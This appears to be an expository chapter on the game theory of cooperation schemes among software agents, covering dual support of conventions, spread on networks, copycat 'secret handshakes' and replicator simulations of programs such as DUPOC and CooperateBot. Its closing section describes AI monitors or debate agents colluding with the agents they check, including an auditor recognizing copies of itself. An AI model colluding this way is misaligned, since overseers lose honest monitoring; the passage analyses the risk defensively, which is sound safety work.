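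### How a better scheme can replace an older one

Dual support can also help a good new scheme get started. Goyal and Janssen (1997), in *Non-Exclusive Conventions and Social Coordination*, imagine 100 researchers who subscribe to electronic networks. Ten use a better network and 90 use an older one. Each researcher's payoff depends on which network the other person uses:

| The researcher uses | The other uses the better network | The other uses the older network |
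|---|---|---|
| Better network | 10 | 4 |
| Older network | 7 | 8 |

The older network is worse but safer, because its users lose less when they deal with someone on the other network. A researcher can also pay an extra fee c to have both, for a payoff of 10 − c with anyone who has the better network and 8 − c with everyone else. Every year, all the researchers choose what would have been best against last year's choices.

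If each researcher is equally likely to meet any other, the better network alone gives about 4.6, the older one 7.9, and both together 8.2 minus the fee c. If the fee is above 0.3, everyone ends up on the older network. If it is below 0.3, everyone subscribes to both for a year, then drops the older one because they can all reach one another on the better network.

The result changes if the researchers stand in a line and each meets only the two nearest people on either side. With a fee of 1, the two researchers at the border between the groups subscribe to both networks, nobody else changes, and the networks coexist. With a fee below 0.5, the border moves until everyone uses the better network, even though it started with only ten users. With a fee above 2, nobody subscribes to both and the older network takes over. These outcomes don't depend on the starting sizes. When everyone meets everyone,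 by contrast, the better network wins whatever the fee if 90 researchers start on it.

The cooperation scheme with the higher payoff is usually also the safer one, because two agents without a common scheme both get 1. Goyal and Janssen prove that in such cases the better convention takes over, however much payoff agents lose by supporting both, if people meet only their neighbors and both groups start large enough. The better scheme may not be the safer one if its users sometimes cooperate blindly. With ε = 0.05, a stranger that defects gets 0.2 more than the simulation-based agent it meets, so the simulation scheme is safer only if cooperating through it is worth at least 0.2 more than cooperating through the other scheme.

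When agents meet at random, a new scheme needs enough users before others gain by adopting it, but it needs far fewer if agents can easily support both schemes. Suppose everyone uses scheme A, which gives a payoff of 3, and a share p of developers switches to scheme B, which gives 3.4. If agents can support only one scheme, the other developers gain by switching only when p is above 45%. If they can add B at a loss of 0.14, they gain by doing so when p is above about 6%. Once everyone supports both, everyone can cooperate through B, and developers recover the 0.14 by dropping A. A group that wants to replace an established scheme should therefore start by making its own easy to add.

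### When dual support protects the older scheme

On some networks, a moderate cost of supporting both schemes hinders the new one more than a high cost does. *A note on general epidemic region for infinite regular graphs* (Yu and Choi, 2019) restates a model that Immorlica and colleagues published in 2007, with infinitely many agents who each have the same number of neighbors. All but a small group start with an old technology, and that group uses a new one. Suppose two users of the new technology get 0.6 each, two users of the old one get 0.4 each, and users of different technologies get nothing. An agent can also support both at a cost of r per neighbor.

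In one of the networks, agents form a line of equal-sized groups, and each agent deals with everyone in the groups just before and after its own. The new technology reaches everyone if r is at most 0.1 or at least 0.2, but not in between. The table shows why, with payoffs averaged per neighbor.

| Cost r | First group next to the new technology | Group after that | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Switches to new (0.30; both would give 0.25 and old 0.20) | Switches in its turn | Spreads |
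| 0.15 | Supports both (0.35; new would give 0.30) | Keeps old (0.40; both would give 0.35) | Stops |
| 0.05 | Supports both (0.45) | Supports both (0.45; old would give 0.40) | Spreads |

At 0.15, the first group supports both technologies and forms a buffer. The group behind it can still reach all its neighbors with the old technology, so it has no reason to add the new one. At 0.05, the burden of adding the new technology is small enough that doing so is worthwhile anyway, and the first group can then drop the old one. At 0.25, nobody supports both, so there is no buffer.

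With the payoffs used for cooperation schemes, a new scheme spreads along the line if supporting both schemes lowers the payoff by at most half of the new scheme's advantage over the old one. If the old scheme gives 3 and supporting both lowers the payoff by 0.14, the new scheme has to give at least 3.28. With the same old scheme, the new one also spreads if supporting both lowers the payoff by at least 1, which is half of what the old scheme adds to the payoff of mutual defection.

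Goyal and Janssen's theorem has no such gap because it places people around a circle, where close neighbors meet almost the same people. In the line of groups, an agent and its neighbor share no contacts. Goyal and Janssen note that conventions coexist over a narrower range of costs when people at the border have more similar neighbors.

Yu and Choi also prove that, among networks in which everyone has the same number of neighbors, the new technology spreads least easily in a tree, a network that branches without forming loops. If each agent has four neighbors and the payoffs are still 0.6 and 0.4, the cost of supporting both technologies has to be 0.05 or less for the new one to spread.

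Oyama and Takahashi (2010), in *Contagion and Uninvadability in Social Networks with Bilingual Option*, study which convention can spread when the network can have any shape. In one example, two users of convention A get 11 each, and two users of B get 10 each. When an A user meets a B user, the A user gets 0 and the B user gets 3. If supporting both conventions lowers a user's payoff by less than 5/3, A can spread from a small group on at least one network, and B can't on any. If it lowers the payoff by more than 40/19 (about 2.1), B can spread from a small group on at least one network, and A can't on any. Between these values, each convention can spread on some network, so the outcome depends on the network's shape.

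They also compare a tree with a ladder in which each player deals with the next player on either side and with the player opposite. Any convention that can spread through the tree can spread through the ladder, but some can spread only through the ladder. In the ladder, the two players at the front of the spread deal with each other, so once both have added the new convention, each can use it with two of their three neighbors and may drop the old one. In the tree, two of the three neighbors of a player at the front still use only the old convention.

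Developers who want to introduce a new scheme should therefore look for a group whose agents deal mostly with one another, such as the companies in one supply chain. A scheme that starts with the same number of scattered users may never spread beyond the first agents that support both schemes.

### Signs that spread until defectors copy them

In the models above, everyone who supports a scheme cooperates through it. Evolutionary game theorists also study how a sign of cooperation, which they call a secret handshake, starts in a population of defectors. Suppose a share x of agents carries the sign, cooperates with other carriers and defects against everyone else. Carriers get an average payoff of 1 + 2x, and defectors get 1. If testing for the sign lowers a carrier's payoff by 0.02, carriers do better than defectors once they make up more than 1% of the population.

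Their success makes the sign worth copying. An agent that carries the sign but always defects gets 4 from each genuine carrier, while genuine carriers get 3 from each other. It also gets 1 from other copycats, which exploit genuine carriers. Copycats therefore always do better than genuine carriers, and their share grows until the sign helps nobody and everyone is back at 1. A few agents with a new sign can then start the process again.

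The share of genuine partners among a scheme's carriers can fall below the one-third threshold after an agent begins to support the scheme. The developer therefore has to keep measuring that share and remove the recognizer if it falls too low.

The cycle doesn't start if the test catches enough copycats. When nearly all carriers are genuine, the test has to catch copycats in more than a third of their meetings, the same rate that deters a player from switching to defection. Exact-copy programs catch every copycat, but they split into camps, as supporters of A and B would if nobody could support both. If a population contains E, E′ and defectors, E and E′ both do better than the defectors, and the more common of the two takes over.

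### Which programs take over

Duclaux and colleagues ran replicator dynamics on the eight programs in the payoff matrix from the section on priors. They started 1,000 populations with random shares of each program and matched the programs at random. Every population reached full cooperation.

The populations did not settle on a single program. The table shows which programs remained:

| Programs that remained | Populations |
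|---|---|
| CooperateBot, DUPOC and TitForTatBot | 955 |
| DUPOC and TitForTatBot | 30 |
| DUPOC only | 8 |
| CooperateBot and DUPOC | 7 |

DUPOC remained in every population, with a final share between 15% and 100%. DUPOC, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot cooperate with one another, so once no other programs are left, they all earn the same and their shares stop changing. But they don't protect the population equally well, because other programs can exploit CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. In every fully cooperative equilibrium of these three programs, DUPOC has a share of at least 1/9.

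The result also depends on which programs are available. Duclaux and colleagues added CupodTrollBot and DupocTrollBot, each of which cooperates with every program except the one it is named after. With these ten programs, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation, and 23 of the 1,000 were still defecting when the simulation ended. DupocTrollBot cooperates with DefectBot and defects against DUPOC, so it raises the defectors' payoffs and lowers those of the program that resists them. Once DUPOC is rare among DefectBots and OBots, it gains only when it meets another copy of itself, so it recovers very slowly.

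When the researchers added CIMCIC and one other proof-based program, every population reached full cooperation again, and CIMCIC survived alongside DUPOC in all of them. DupocTrollBot looks for DUPOC's exact text, so it cooperates with CIMCIC. A developer who submits CIMCIC instead of another DUPOC loses no cooperation with DUPOCs and makes the whole group harder to target.

These runs assume that DUPOC finds no proof in the two unsettled pairings. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of the populations of eight programs reached full cooperation, and the other 41 were still defecting at the end.

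The random starts also favor cooperation, because DUPOC begins with an eighth of the population on average, while a new scheme in the real world begins with a tiny share. Real schemes also take resources to run, but the model doesn't count the compute for DUPOC's proof searches.

### Cheaper programs that rely on the careful ones

The outcome is quite different when inspecting other agents lowers an agent's payoff. Suppose DUPOC's proof search lowers its payoff by 0.10, as in the running example, and the population contains only CooperateBot, DUPOC and DefectBot. While nobody defects, CooperateBots earn 3 and DUPOCs earn 2.90, so CooperateBots become more common. Once CooperateBots make up more than two thirds of the population, DefectBots earn more than both other types.

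One mix, about 57% CooperateBots, 33% DUPOCs and 10% DefectBots, gives all three programs the same payoff, 2.70. But a small disturbance leads to growing swings around this mix, and replicator dynamics take almost every population to mutual defection. DUPOCs can't recover from there unless their share is above 5%, because below that they don't make up for the payoff they lose by searching.

DUPOCs protect CooperateBots by making defection unprofitable, and the CooperateBots' developers contribute nothing to this protection. PrudentBots remove this benefit by defecting against CooperateBots, which would get 0 in a population of PrudentBots. But a DUPOC cooperates with PrudentBots without the burden of running the second test. DUPOCs can therefore spread among PrudentBots, and then CooperateBots can spread among DUPOCs.

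Developers can slow this down by making inspection more efficient. If the search lowers a DUPOC's payoff by 0.01 instead of 0.10, CooperateBots gain on DUPOCs only a tenth as fast, and DUPOCs need a share of only 0.5% to recover among defectors. Developers may also notice the defectors and change their programs before the population collapses, which replicator dynamics don't allow for.

### Agents that learn

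Many agents will learn their behavior instead of following a rule that a developer wrote. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, study two players who each adjust a single number, θ, step by step in whatever direction raises their own payoff. A player's probability of cooperating rises with their own θ and, γ times as strongly, with the other player's. When γ is 0, neither player's behavior depends on the other's θ.

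Todorov and colleagues calculate the value of γ above which this selfish learning initially moves toward cooperation. Each player starts by cooperating half the time. With the payoffs used here, a player who raises their probability of cooperating by one percentage point loses 0.01 directly. This also raises the other player's probability by γ points, and each of those points adds 0.03 to the first player's payoff, so the first player gains overall when γ is above 1/3.

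In this calculation, a player's incentive depends on how strongly the other player responds. If a developer's agent responds to its counterparts' code, they have a reason to learn to cooperate, even if they don't respond to the agent. If the agent ignores their code, selfish learning leads them to defect against it.

Learning may not produce this responsiveness by itself. The researchers also let small neural networks learn how strongly to respond. Networks that started with a response ratio of 1.5, well above the threshold, reached high joint payoffs, but those that started at zero did not reliably do so. Some developer may therefore have to build in the response at the start, just as some developer has to be the first to support a scheme.

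In this simple model, both players see each other's numbers exactly and play a single game with two actions. The threshold describes only the first steps from the middle, so a player near either extreme may face different incentives.

### When cooperation between agents is the danger

So far, more cooperation has meant higher payoffs for the owners. Duclaux and colleagues treat the same result as a warning, because some methods for making AI safe rely on agents that challenge or monitor each other. In a debate, for example, each agent should point out the other's errors. If each agent would gain by reporting the other, but both would prefer that neither reports than that both do, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If they cooperate, both stay silent, and the people who set up the debate are worse off.

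In the simulations, this cooperation needs no messages or secret agreement. Programs that cooperate with one another earn more, so they become more common. A similar process could occur if agents evaluated each other and developers kept those that scored best. Duclaux and colleagues tested only small programs, but they expect more collusion among advanced language models as the models learn more about one another.

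A developer of a monitoring agent should therefore leave out any scheme that the monitored agents could use to get the monitor to cooperate with them. The formula for choosing which schemes to recognize still applies, but it has to use the payoffs of the people who rely on the monitor. They lose when the monitor and a misbehaving agent cooperate, so each new partner the monitor gains lowers the value of the recognized set.

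The same agent may need to cooperate in one role and refuse in another. Suppose a company uses copies of one model both to negotiate with suppliers and to audit its negotiators' work. A recognizer that helps the negotiators cooperate with other copies would also let the auditor recognize the negotiator it is checking. The company can remove the auditor's recognizer or hide the negotiator's code and identity from the auditor. Hiding them may not be enough if the auditor can recognize a copy of itself from the work it checks.
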